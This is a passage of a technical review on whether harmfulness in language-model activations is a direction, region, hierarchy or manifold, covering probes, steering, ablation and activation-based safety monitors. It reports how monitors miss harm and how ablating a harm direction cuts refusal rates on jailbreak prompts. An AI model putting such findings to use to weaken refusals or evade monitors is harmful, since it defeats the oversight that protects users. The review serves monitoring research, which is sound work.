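# Is harmfulness a direction, a region or a hierarchy in model representations?

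## What the four accounts of harmfulness claim

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Each of its layers represents every token (a word or a piece of a word) as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Developers want these models to refuse requests for help with poisoning or fraud, and researchers have searched the lists for what distinguishes such requests from ordinary ones. They have found differences fairly easily but disagree about what shape harmfulness takes. It could be a single direction in the space of possible lists, with harmful requests lying further along it than harmless ones. It could also be a region with a boundary, a hierarchy in which broad kinds of harm contain narrower kinds, or a curved surface.

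Whether harmfulness is a direction, a region or a hierarchy matters to anyone building a monitor or trying to change a model's behaviour from the inside. Measuring one direction takes only a few thousand multiplications, but a monitor that does only this misses any harm represented in other directions. Similarly, anyone who changes a model's internal activations has to choose a direction in which to change them. General theory has offered little help so far. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) review proposals that concepts are directions, polytopes (flat-sided solids in any number of dimensions), manifolds or hierarchies in *Xeno-Interpretability*, and conclude that the field has no accepted theory of how language models organise meaning.

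### Activations, probes and interventions

An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. If the list has 4,096 entries, the activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running activation called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds the result of its computation to it. If the stream holds (1, 0) and a layer adds (0.5, 2), the next layer receives (1.5, 2). Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "bank", whose activation starts out the same in every sentence and shifts towards the riverbank sense when "mud" and "fish" appear nearby.

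Each token in a request has its own activation, and a researcher has to reduce these to one. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses two methods. One keeps only the last token's activation. The other takes the largest value in each dimension across all tokens. For a two-token request with activations (1, 4) and (3, 2), the first method gives (3, 2) and the second gives (3, 4).

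A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. A linear probe has a list of weights w, with one weight for each entry of the activation h. It computes the score w·h by multiplying each weight by the matching entry and adding the products. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. When w has length 1, as it does here, the score is the activation's projection onto w, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction. The probe flags a request when the score passes a threshold t.

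The simplest way to compute w is the difference in means, which is the mean of the harmful activations minus the mean of the harmless ones. If the harmful activations are (4, 1) and (2, 3), their mean is (3, 2); if the harmless ones are (1, 0) and (−1, 2), their mean is (0, 1); the difference is (3, 1). This method requires deciding which examples count as harmful. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), which lists harmless and harmful among its examples of a two-way concept, sorts examples by the label the model predicts instead of the true one. That choice suits a study of how the model classifies, but a monitor built that way would reproduce the model's mistakes.

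Unlike probing, steering changes the model's computation, most simply by replacing the activation h with h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets the strength. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the bridge. Ablation instead removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction, replacing h with h − (w·h)w, where w is a vector of length 1 in that direction. For example, ablating the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 1) leaves (0, 1).

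Studies of detection often report two numbers. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three harmful requests score 5, 3 and 1 and three harmless ones score 4, 2 and 0, the harmful request scores higher in six of the nine possible pairings, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is a stricter measure. It is the share of harmful requests that score above a threshold that only 1% of harmless requests pass. This rate can be very low even when AUROC is high. If 2% of harmless requests score above every harmful one and the rest score below them all, the AUROC is 0.98 but the detection rate at 1% false alarms is zero. Llorente-Saguer measured an AUROC of 0.94 and a detection rate of 0.30 for a deployed safety classifier with nine billion parameters.

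### A direction, and the hypothesis behind it

According to the direction account, there is one vector w and one threshold t such that a request is harmful when w·h > t. If so, poisoning, fraud and harassment should all score high on the same w, and so should a kind of harm that nobody included when fitting w.

A stricter version concerns pairs of requests that differ only in harmfulness, such as how to get back into one's own email account and how to get into an ex-wife's. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) defines a concept as linearly encoded when switching it on, with everything else fixed, always moves the representation by a positive multiple of the same vector v. The threshold version is much weaker. It requires only that harmful and harmless requests fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary, so the shifts between paired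 requests can point in very different directions. This difference matters for steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested one standard steering method on 36 behaviours and found it more reliable where the shifts between paired examples agreed in direction.

The direction account draws on a wider idea, the linear representation hypothesis. This idea goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers (vectors) that early language models learned for single words. In 2013 researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as though gender were a direction. The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one popular set of embeddings solved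 75% of such analogies on the usual test and under 30% on a larger one.

In the current version of the hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in a 2022 paper, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. A large share of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and never test it.

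Whether the hypothesis is true depends on how strongly it is stated. The strong form, that every feature is a direction, has clear counterexamples. A type of recurrent network stores token positions in concentric shells, and language models place the days of the week around a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is close to unfalsifiable because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone making such a claim specify the model, layer, feature and test data. Their best example is a network that other researchers had trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Human annotators' label "harmful" may well have the same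 problem as the black-or-white label and differ slightly from the distinction the model uses. If so, a linear probe's low accuracy would be as much evidence of a mismatched label as of a nonlinear representation.

Some theoretical work addresses why models would represent concepts as directions. Jiang and colleagues built a simplified model of language in which yes-or-no concepts determine the next word, and proved that next-word training by gradient descent pushes the vectors for a given concept towards being parallel. Lee and colleagues point out that such proofs cover only a network's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Methods that measure harmfulness in a middle layer therefore have only experimental support.

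### Regions, hierarchies and curved surfaces

The region account starts from the harmless requests. They fill a bounded part of activation space, and harm is whatever falls outside. The simplest region is a ball, the set of activations within distance r of a centre c, or ‖h − c‖ ≤ r. A more flexible one is the overlap of several half-spaces, each lying on one side of a flat boundary: w₁·h ≤ b₁, w₂·h ≤ b₂ and so on, with a request flagged as soon as it breaks any one condition. The overlap is a polytope and each boundary is one of its facets. (One can equally draw the region around the harmful requests, which gives different predictions about anything unusual.)

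The idea that concepts are regions is older than language models. Pierucci and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who described concepts as regions in spaces organised by similarity. Regions and directions are compatible. In Beckmann and Queloz's account, cats form a cluster because they all score high on directions such as furriness and pointy ears. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models activation space as many local regions, each with its own few directions of variation, so the direction worth measuring depends on which region an activation is in.

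If the safe region is a polytope, different kinds of harm should cross different facets, and a probe trained on one kind should do badly on another. Any activation outside the region is flagged, whether it comes from a new kind of harm or from a harmless but unusual request. Balls and polytopes are both convex, so the midpoint between two safe activations must also be safe, which researchers can test.

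In the hierarchy account, harms are organized mainly by which ones contain others. For example, harm contains violence, and violence contains poisoning. Each concept A has a region R(A), and B is a kind of A exactly when R(B) lies inside R(A). The concepts form a tree, and the distance between two of them is the number of steps along it. If poisoning and shooting are under violence, phishing is under deception, and violence and deception are under harm, then poisoning is two steps from shooting (up to violence and down again) and four from phishing. If the account is right, measured distances between activations should follow these step counts, and general descriptions should be nearer the root than specific ones.

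Trees are hard to draw in flat space because their branches multiply faster than the room available. A tree that doubles at every level has 1,024 branches at level ten, while a flat circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63. Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, and a circle of radius r there has circumference 2π sinh r, which is roughly 69,000 at radius 10. Some image-text models learn to arrange content in hyperbolic space, using a coordinate system called the Lorentz model. Flat space can also hold trees if it has enough dimensions, and the proposed sign of a hierarchy there is that the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Lee and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak, because the comparison with random vectors that is meant to show the right angle is special gives that result for largely trivial algebraic reasons.

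On the manifold account, harmful activations lie on a curve or curved surface of few dimensions within the larger space. An activation is h = φ(z), where z is a coordinate such as severity and φ is a smooth nonlinear map. Straight-line distance is misleading on such a surface. Two opposite points on a circle of radius 3 are 6 apart in a straight line but 9.42 apart along the circle, and the straight line passes through the middle, where there may be no data. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proved that if the similarity of nearby activations falls in step with the distance between the concept values they represent, then path lengths along the manifold equal path lengths in the concept, up to a constant factor. In GPT-2, a small model, they found that the years of the twentieth century lie on a curve that bends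 through several dimensions. The rank correlation between position along the curve and the order of the years was above 0.99. If the account holds for harm, severity should change smoothly along a bend, and steering in a straight line should eventually leave the surface.

Modell and colleagues' definition of a feature also shows that the accounts are not sharply separated. They define a feature as any set of values with a distance between them. A single value gives an ordinary direction, a set with tree distances gives a hierarchy, and an interval or a circle gives a curve.

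### Three harms in two dimensions

Suppose every harmless request lies within distance 1 of the origin, and two harms lie at (3, 0) and (0, 3). Projecting onto the direction w = (1, 1)/√2 gives each harm a score of 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 and every harmless request a score of at most 1. A threshold of 1.5 separates them perfectly, so a researcher with only these data would report a harm direction.

If we add a third harm at (−3, −3), its score is −6/√2 = −4.24, far below that of every harmless request, so the probe classifies it as harmless. Refitting the probe does not help. The three harms average to (0, 0), the centre of the harmless disc, so if the harmless requests are spread evenly, the difference in means is zero and gives no direction. No other direction works either, because any straight boundary with all three harms on one side also has their average, a harmless point, on that side.

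A ball of radius 2 around the origin separates the harms from the harmless disc, since the harms lie at distances 3, 3 and 4.24. Three half-spaces also work. If a request counts as safe when x ≤ 2, y ≤ 2 and −(x + y)/√2 ≤ 2, each harm breaks exactly one condition and the whole harmless disc satisfies all three. The ball and the half-spaces fit these data equally well, but they disagree elsewhere. The point (1, −3) is 3.16 from the origin, so the ball classifies it as harmful, but it meets all three conditions, so the half-spaces classify it as safe. The ball is right if the point is a fourth kind of harm and wrong if it is an innocent question in an unusual dialect.

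The same three points also fit the other accounts. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) could be two types of violence with a common parent somewhere along (1, 1), while (−3, −3) belongs to a separate branch for fraud. Alternatively, all three could lie on a closed curve around the harmless requests. The midpoint between (3, 0) and (−3, −3) is (0, −1.5), which is inside the ball of radius 2, so steering in a straight line from one harm to the other would pass through the ball's safe region.

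### Why a good fit settles little

The accounts overlap by definition. A direction with a threshold is a half-space, which is a region with one facet. Even the ball can become a direction if we add a coordinate. If we append x² + y² to each point of the example, the harms get 9, 9 and 18 in the new coordinate and no harmless request gets more than 1, so the direction (0, 0, 1) separates the harms from the harmless requests. Neural network layers compute curved functions like this one, so harmfulness could be a ball at one layer and a half-space a few layers later.

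The larger problem is that in high dimensions straight boundaries can separate almost anything. Thomas Cover, an information theorist, worked out in the 1960s how many ways of sorting p points into two classes a flat boundary can achieve. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the proof. Consider boundaries through the origin in N dimensions and write C(p, N) for the number of achievable sortings. Add one more point. Where some boundary that achieves the old sorting can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny nudge puts the point on either side, so one sorting becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so the sortings that double number C(p, N − 1). Hence

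C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and working this back to a single point gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (p − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to N − 1].

A threshold lets the boundary lie away from the origin and acts as one additional dimension, so a probe with a threshold in d dimensions has N = d + 1. For four points on a plane, p = 4 and N = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible sortings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing sortings are the ones that group opposite corners together. When p is no larger than d + 1, the sum includes every coefficient and the count is 2 to the power p, which is every possible sorting.

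With 200 training prompts and activations with 4,096 entries, some direction separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones perfectly, provided the points are in general position (roughly, no accidental alignments). This would be true even if a coin toss had assigned the labels. By the same formula, it would take 8,194 prompts before half of all random labellings became impossible to fit. A perfect score on the training set is therefore no evidence for a harm direction. A better fit from a polytope is also no evidence for a region, since extra facets make any labelling easier to fit.

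Evidence has to come from prompts that were not used in fitting, and preferably from a different source. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in one standard collection all end in a full stop, while the harmless instructions in another mostly do not. A classifier that used only final punctuation would separate the two almost perfectly, even on held-out prompts. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped the punctuation before fitting anything.

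### What can be read, what is used, what shape the data have

A probe that holds up on new prompts from new sources shows that harmfulness can be read from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Lee and colleagues build this distinction into their definition. A feature is linearly represented when some linear map of the activation predicts it to within a stated error on stated data. The model uses that representation when changing it changes the output in the matching way. Probes provide evidence about the first condition, but only interventions provide evidence about the second. The overall shape of the set of activations is a third question, which can be answered without answering either of the others.

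Even claims about reading a feature from activations do not all imply one another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that features are stored linearly from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier separated self-harm posts from control posts well in a Gemma model, although the two groups differed only slightly along the difference-in-means vector. The paper concludes that the signal is spread across the activation space. That may be true, but a small gap along one vector does not rule out a larger gap along another.

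Reading a concept with a probe and pushing the model with a steering vector also call for different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows this by changing the coordinates. If the first coordinate switches from metres to decimetres, its values grow tenfold. A steering vector (1, 1) then becomes (10, 1), while a probe (1, 1) has to become (0.1, 1) to keep its scores the same. The two vectors were identical and are now 79 degrees apart, although the model has not changed. A difference in direction between a probe and a steering vector is therefore weak evidence that they concern different concepts, unless there is a reason to trust the coordinates. Yao and colleagues add that steering depends on a vector's length, whereas ablation depends only on the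 line it lies along, so success with both does not quite confirm the same claim.

Researchers have not yet pursued all these questions as far for harmfulness as they have for the days of the week and months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several models arrange both in circles. They called such a feature irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They still called the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane. Altering the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the researchers took the circle to be the unit of computation.

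Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February. The addition happens at layer 18, before the circle for the answer forms, and largely in 28 neurons that are also used for ordinary arithmetic. When the researchers copied the intermediate result into a plain addition problem, the model tended to output 14 and never output a month. The two studies are probably compatible, because altering the circle at the input changes the starting month, which would change the answer however the model adds.

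*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether the weekday ring is continuous. Moving an early-layer activation steadily around the ring barely changed the output near each day but changed it quickly in between. If the stretch between Monday and Tuesday represented Monday evening, mentioning the hour should move activations along it. The hour shifted them by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and "very rainy" shifted them about as much. Pushing the activation along the ring also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The model had seven clusters, and researchers had drawn the smooth curve through them. A curve through the average activations of mild, moderate and severe harms would look just as smooth, but it would be meaningful only if the activations of real requests of intermediate severity fell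 along it.

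## How well a single direction reads harmful requests

The direction account is the easiest of the four to test. If harmfulness is a direction, a linear probe fitted to a couple of hundred requests should also work on requests from other sources. Llorente-Saguer tried this on 12 small models and found a direction that worked well in each. In the same experiments, the direction depended heavily on choices unrelated to harm, such as which token's activation the researcher keeps.

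### The test on twelve models

The models belong to four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3) and have 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Llorente-Saguer used three versions from each family: a base model trained only to predict text, an instruction-tuned model further trained to answer users and refuse harmful requests, and a variant that no longer refuses.

The fitting data were 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and 100 harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca. Another 50 of each were used to choose the layer. The test set had 670 harmful requests: 370 from AdvBench and 300 from two collections not used for fitting, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. It also had 750 harmless requests: 500 from Alpaca and 250 from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

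The difference in means reached an average AUROC of 0.975. A second method computes w·(x − y) for a direction w and every pair of a harmful activation x and a harmless activation y, then applies an S-shaped function that maps large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative ones to nearly 0. The average over all 10,000 pairs is a smooth approximation of AUROC, so the method can increase it by adjusting w in small steps, starting from the difference in means. The resulting directions had an average AUROC of 0.982, with scores from 0.970 to 0.991. Random directions scored between 0.54 and 0.74.

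Larger models gave similar results. The difference in means scored between 0.98 and 0.995 in versions of Qwen3.5 with two, four and nine billion parameters. These scores come from good conditions, since all the test requests were single, cleanly written and in English.

### Why the detection rate matters more

At a 1% false alarm rate, the better method caught 79.7% of harmful requests on average and the difference in means caught 70.6%. Their AUROCs differ by only 0.007, so comparing AUROCs alone would make the choice between them seem unimportant.

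AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag a third of all harmless requests. Nobody would run a monitor at those thresholds, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. At a false alarm rate of 1%, which most people would call strict, the better probe would flag about 80 of the harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 13 would be correct.

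Llorente-Saguer ran four existing detectors on the same test set. Three are separate language models trained to classify requests. The fourth, Latent Guard, uses the activations of the answering model, as the probes do.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Probe, pairwise method | 0.982 | 0.797 |
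| Probe, difference in means | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 0.304 |

Despite its high AUROC, ShieldGemma would catch only about 30 of the 100 harmful requests in the example. It caught 80 to 95% of harmful requests when the harmless set was only Alpaca's everyday instructions, but 15 to 31% when the harmless set was XSTest. XSTest's innocent questions contain alarming words and scored about as high as real requests for harm. Only a few such questions are needed to raise the 1% threshold above the scores of most harmful requests.

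WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 both outperform the probe, so the probe's main advantage is speed. Each classifier needs its own pass through a large model, which took 50 to 74 milliseconds, while the probe added about 4 milliseconds to a pass the answering model was already making.

The average of 79.7% also slightly overstates the probe's performance, since over half of the harmful test requests came from the collection used for fitting. Against Alpaca, the probe caught 87% of AdvBench requests but only 60% of HarmBench's and 65% of JailbreakBench's. Strangely, the last two figures rose to 77% and 81% against XSTest. One possible reason, which Llorente-Saguer did not test, is that the harmful collections are mostly commands and XSTest is mostly questions. This difference would help a probe that partly responds to sentence form.

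These detection rates are imprecise. One percent of 750 harmless requests is seven or eight, so a few unusual prompts determine the threshold. For the Qwen2.5 variant that no longer refuses, the measured rate is 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.84.

### Two readings of the same activations

The results above come from taking the largest activation in each dimension across a request's tokens. On the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared this with using only the last token's activations. The requests were placed inside each model's chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. At the same layer of the same model, the two methods gave directions about 73° apart on average. Each direction had an AUROC of about 0.99 on activations from its own method. When tested on activations from the other method, the directions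 still scored 0.98 and 0.94.

These directions overlap only slightly, but more than chance would produce, so Llorente-Saguer understates what they share by calling them nearly orthogonal. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is almost always within a few degrees of 90°, and its cosine is typically about 0.03. The cosine of 73° is 0.29, roughly nine times as large.

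Some disagreement between the two directions is also likely even if a model has only one harm feature, because taking the largest value in each dimension can combine values from different tokens into a point that the model never computed at any single token. The two directions therefore describe different sets of points, so an angle between them is weak evidence that the model represents harm in two ways.

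With last-token activations, adding the chat template also raised average detection from 0.693 to 0.908, a bigger gain than switching between the two fitting methods. This is presumably because the template's last token comes after the whole request, right before the model answers, whereas without the template the last token is part of whatever word the user ended on.

To test whether any harm signal remained without the difference-in-means direction, Llorente-Saguer removed it from every activation and fitted a new direction from scratch. Average AUROC fell to 0.598 with the largest-value method (on requests without the template) and to 0.780 with last-token activations. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction rather than spread over many.

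This conclusion doesn't follow, because the test would give a large drop almost regardless of how the model represents harm. Let d be the difference in means, and let w be d scaled to length 1. Removing w changes the difference between the averages to d − (w·d)w, which is zero. Harmful and harmless requests then have the same average score along any new direction. If each group is also spread symmetrically around its average, a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one exactly half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5.

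For example, suppose a model has two separate harm features, with harmful requests averaging (1, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0). Either feature alone is a usable detector. Removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 turns each activation (x, y) into ((x − y)/2, (y − x)/2), so both groups now average (0, 0). Removing one direction has stopped both features from working as detectors, and the result would be the same with fifty features.

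An imbalance between the groups might explain why AUROC stayed as high as 0.780. Alternatively, the averages from 100 AdvBench requests may not match those of the other collections, in which case harm in HarmBench lies partly along a different direction. The 0.780 figure is also uncertain, because the paper reports both 0.813 and 0.601 for Llama-3.2 on what seems to be the same last-token test.

Llorente-Saguer also ran a more informative version of the test, removing the last-token direction from the largest-value activations, where nothing forces the averages to coincide. AUROC changed by at most 0.02 after refitting. A monitor can therefore detect harm without the last-token direction, so neither direction is the only one that works.

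### How training moves the direction

A direction fitted to a base model may not work well on the instruction-tuned version. In Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama-3.2, instruction tuning rotated the difference-in-means direction by 17° to 39°, and the base model's direction lost at most 0.010 AUROC when applied to the tuned model. In Gemma-3, the direction rotated by 73°. The base model's direction then had an AUROC of 0.922 and a detection rate of 0.175 on the tuned model, compared with 0.979 and 0.751 for a refitted direction.

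Geometry explains much of this. If a probe is tilted by an angle θ from the difference in means, the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores is multiplied by cos θ. At 39°, 78% of the gap remains, and at 73° only 29% does. Refitting restores performance, so a developer who retrains a model should also refit its monitor. Checking the old monitor's AUROC isn't enough, because an AUROC of 0.92 looks acceptable even though the monitor misses more than 80% of harmful requests.

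The variants that no longer refuse had AUROCs within 0.007 of those of the instruction-tuned models (0.003 according to the paper's summary). Detection rates varied more, falling from 0.834 to 0.718 in Qwen2.5 and rising from 0.857 to 0.894 in Llama-3.2. These models comply with requests that their activations still distinguish as harmful. Compliance therefore doesn't prove that a model failed to represent the harm, and a monitor can still detect harmful requests after a model stops refusing them. This fits with steering evidence that models encode harm and refusal separately.

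Base models, which have had no training in refusal, scored 0.970 to 0.987, so most of the signal must exist before safety training. The probe could be detecting something as simple as subject matter, and it would be a stretch to call that recognition of harm.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) used more closely matched requests and found a much weaker signal in base models. It used 16 pairs, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. The study took last-token activations from 14 models, used the difference between the harmful and harmless means as the direction, and scored each request along it. It then measured the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Most instruction-tuned models had gaps of about 4 to 8. Base models and some uncensored fine-tunes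 had gaps of 0.5 to 1.4, or an AUROC of roughly 0.64 to 0.84 if the scores are normally distributed. Even these figures are inflated, because Messenger measured the gaps on the same pairs used to fit the direction.

The two studies may disagree because their methods read different tokens. Both of Messenger's example requests end with "at home", so the activation at the last token can distinguish them only if the model has carried information forward from the word "explosive". A base model's training gives it little pressure to do this. The largest-value method includes the activation at "explosive" itself, where the difference is clear. If so, a base model has information about dangerous words but does not necessarily use it to represent whether the whole request is harmful.

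In one of Messenger's variants without refusals, based on Llama 3.1, the gap fell to 3.33 and the direction turned by about 73°. In another, based on Gemma 2, the gap was 4.54 and the direction turned by about 33°. The Llama gap still corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99, although Messenger describes the result as a collapse. A monitor refitted to each variant would probably work on both, but one carried over from the original Llama model might not.

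### Different domains and languages

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, tested linear probes on a much wider range of material. Their tests covered eight domains, including law, finance and social media, as well as implicit hate speech, prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and 16 languages other than English. They used eight models with up to three billion parameters.

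To choose a layer, they used linear discriminant analysis, which improves on the difference in means by giving less weight to noisy dimensions. If harmful and harmless requests differ by (1, 1) on average, but the second coordinate has nine times the variance within each group, the method gives the direction (1, 1/9). They then fitted an ordinary linear probe at the chosen layer, with 250 safe and 250 unsafe examples per domain and 100 of each per language.

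The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the probe flags). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. With Llama-3.2-3B, F1 was 0.99 in finance, 0.98 in law, about 0.80 to 0.83 on social media and 0.75 on implicit hate speech. The score on implicit hate speech is only 0.08 above the 0.67 that a probe would get by flagging everything in a test set that is half unsafe, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

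Across the 16 languages, the same model scored from 0.75 in Arabic to 0.835 in German. The lowest score for any model was 0.53, in Thai.

Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate direction for every domain and every language because they think what counts as unsafe depends on context. They did not report how similar the directions were. Their results therefore support only the claim that some direction works to some degree in each setting, not the title's broader suggestion that one direction works everywhere. Researchers have separately examined whether kinds of harm share a direction, using probes for 55 kinds.

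It is also doubtful that languages share a single harm direction. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that harm features and features for the language of the text are most entangled in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, while in Gemma the entanglement largely disappears in those layers. A direction fitted to English requests might carry over to other languages better in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, but that would need to be tested.

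The best scores in the domain tests may depend heavily on vocabulary. In BERT, an older model, Ermellino and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.97 for education and 0.98 for human resources at the embedding layer. Each token's representation there comes from a lookup table and contains nothing about the surrounding words, so a probe can use little beyond which words a text contains. BERT's twelve later layers added essentially nothing in these two domains. On implicit hate speech, where individual words are weaker evidence, AUROC rose from 0.73 at the embedding layer to 0.79 at the last layer.

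The probes beat several dedicated safety classifiers by wide margins, but the comparison favours the probes. Each probe was trained on 500 labelled examples of the same policy it was tested on, while the classifiers used their own general definitions of harm, even for questions such as whether a request violates European privacy law.

### The harm score from layer to layer

The studies above each use a single layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, examined all layers of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. At each layer they fitted a direction by linear discriminant analysis and scored requests by the cosine between that direction and the last token's activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests scored near zero until about layer 8, rose through the middle layers and ended above 0.4, while harmless requests stayed around zero.

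Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted a new direction at every layer and did not compare directions between layers. The rising curve shows that harmful and harmless requests become easier to separate with depth when the best direction is used at each layer. This does not establish that a single quantity builds up along a fixed direction as the model processes a request.

They summarised each curve with seven numbers, including its final value, how steadily it rises and the first layer at which it passes a set threshold, and trained a tiny classifier on them. On OLMo2-7B, the classifier averaged an F1 of 0.893 over eight test collections, compared with 0.878 for the final value alone. On jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, it scored 0.984, compared with 0.963. The final value therefore accounts for most of the performance, and adding information from earlier layers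 improves it slightly.

The threshold layer differs between kinds of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B it was on average layer 7 for jailbreaks, 9 for violence, 14 for direct harmful requests and 19 for social stereotypes. Jailbreaks may cross the threshold early because they have a recognisable style, with role-play and elaborate set-ups, which is detectable before the request's purpose is. This is likelier than Mohammad and Bayazıt's explanation for their success with jailbreaks, which is that the intent is concealed at first and becomes detectable only gradually. If that were so, jailbreaks should cross the threshold later than direct requests, but they cross it seven layers earlier.

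Mohammad and Bayazıt give too little attention to two of their control experiments. When they replaced the fitted directions with random ones, F1 was still 0.77 to 0.80, so fitting the directions added only about ten points. When they used the first token instead of the last, F1 was 0.79 to 0.82. These models process text from left to right, so the first token's activation cannot contain information about the rest of the request. Unless there is a mistake somewhere, a large part of the score comes from how requests in these collections begin.

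The training data and the jailbreak test also draw on the same source. To check how much this raised the score, Mohammad and Bayazıt selected 412 jailbreaks that shared little wording with the training data and used different strategies. F1 fell from 0.984 to 0.957, and the lead over the best dedicated classifier shrank from 1.5 to 0.9 points.

They also report that the directions are very stable, with cosines above 0.97 when fitted to different random samples of the training data. But each sample contained 80% of the data, so any two shared most of their examples. The high cosines show that the fitting method gives consistent results on one dataset, but they don't show whether another dataset, or another way of extracting activations, would give the same direction.

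### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

There is good evidence, across model families, sizes and stages of training, that harmful requests usually score higher than harmless ones along some directions. Concluding that the model represents harmfulness as one of these directions also requires showing that the direction is the only one and that the model relies on it. The 73° angle between two equally good detectors is evidence against there being only one, and probe scores alone cannot show that the model relies on the direction.

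Ermellino and colleagues tried to close this gap with what they call a causal validation. They took activations that the probe had correctly flagged as unsafe, subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction, and ran the same probe on the results. Nearly all of them changed to safe, while subtracting a random direction had little effect. Subtracting the probe's direction has to lower the score, because the score is w·h + b, where w is that direction, h is the activation and b is a constant. If w has length 1 and an activation scores 2 against a threshold of 1, subtracting 1.5w lowers its score to 0.5. The language model took no part in the test after producing the original activations, so the result only describes the probe.

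One of Messenger's models, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1, complied with 97% of harmful requests despite having a clear harm direction. Its gap was 5.45 standard deviations, well within the normal range for safety-trained models, and its direction was close to the original model's. Across all 14 models, Messenger found that larger gaps were only loosely associated with less compliance (a correlation of −0.55, and a rank correlation of −0.42 that could easily be chance).

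Mohammad and Bayazıt come closer to a real test because they intervened while the model was running. On 200 jailbreak prompts, ablating the harm direction at a middle layer lowered the refusal rate from 94.5% to 61% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 93% to 58.5% in OLMo2-7B. Ablating it near the beginning or end of the network lowered the rate by less than seven percentage points. They did not try ablating a random direction at the middle layer, so some of the drop could come from disturbing the model at a sensitive point. Even if the whole drop is due to the harm direction, the model might refuse less because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects the harm but no longer acts on it. Telling these apart requires an intervention that changes the model's judgement of a request without also changing its tendency to refuse.

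## One direction for all harms, or one for each kind

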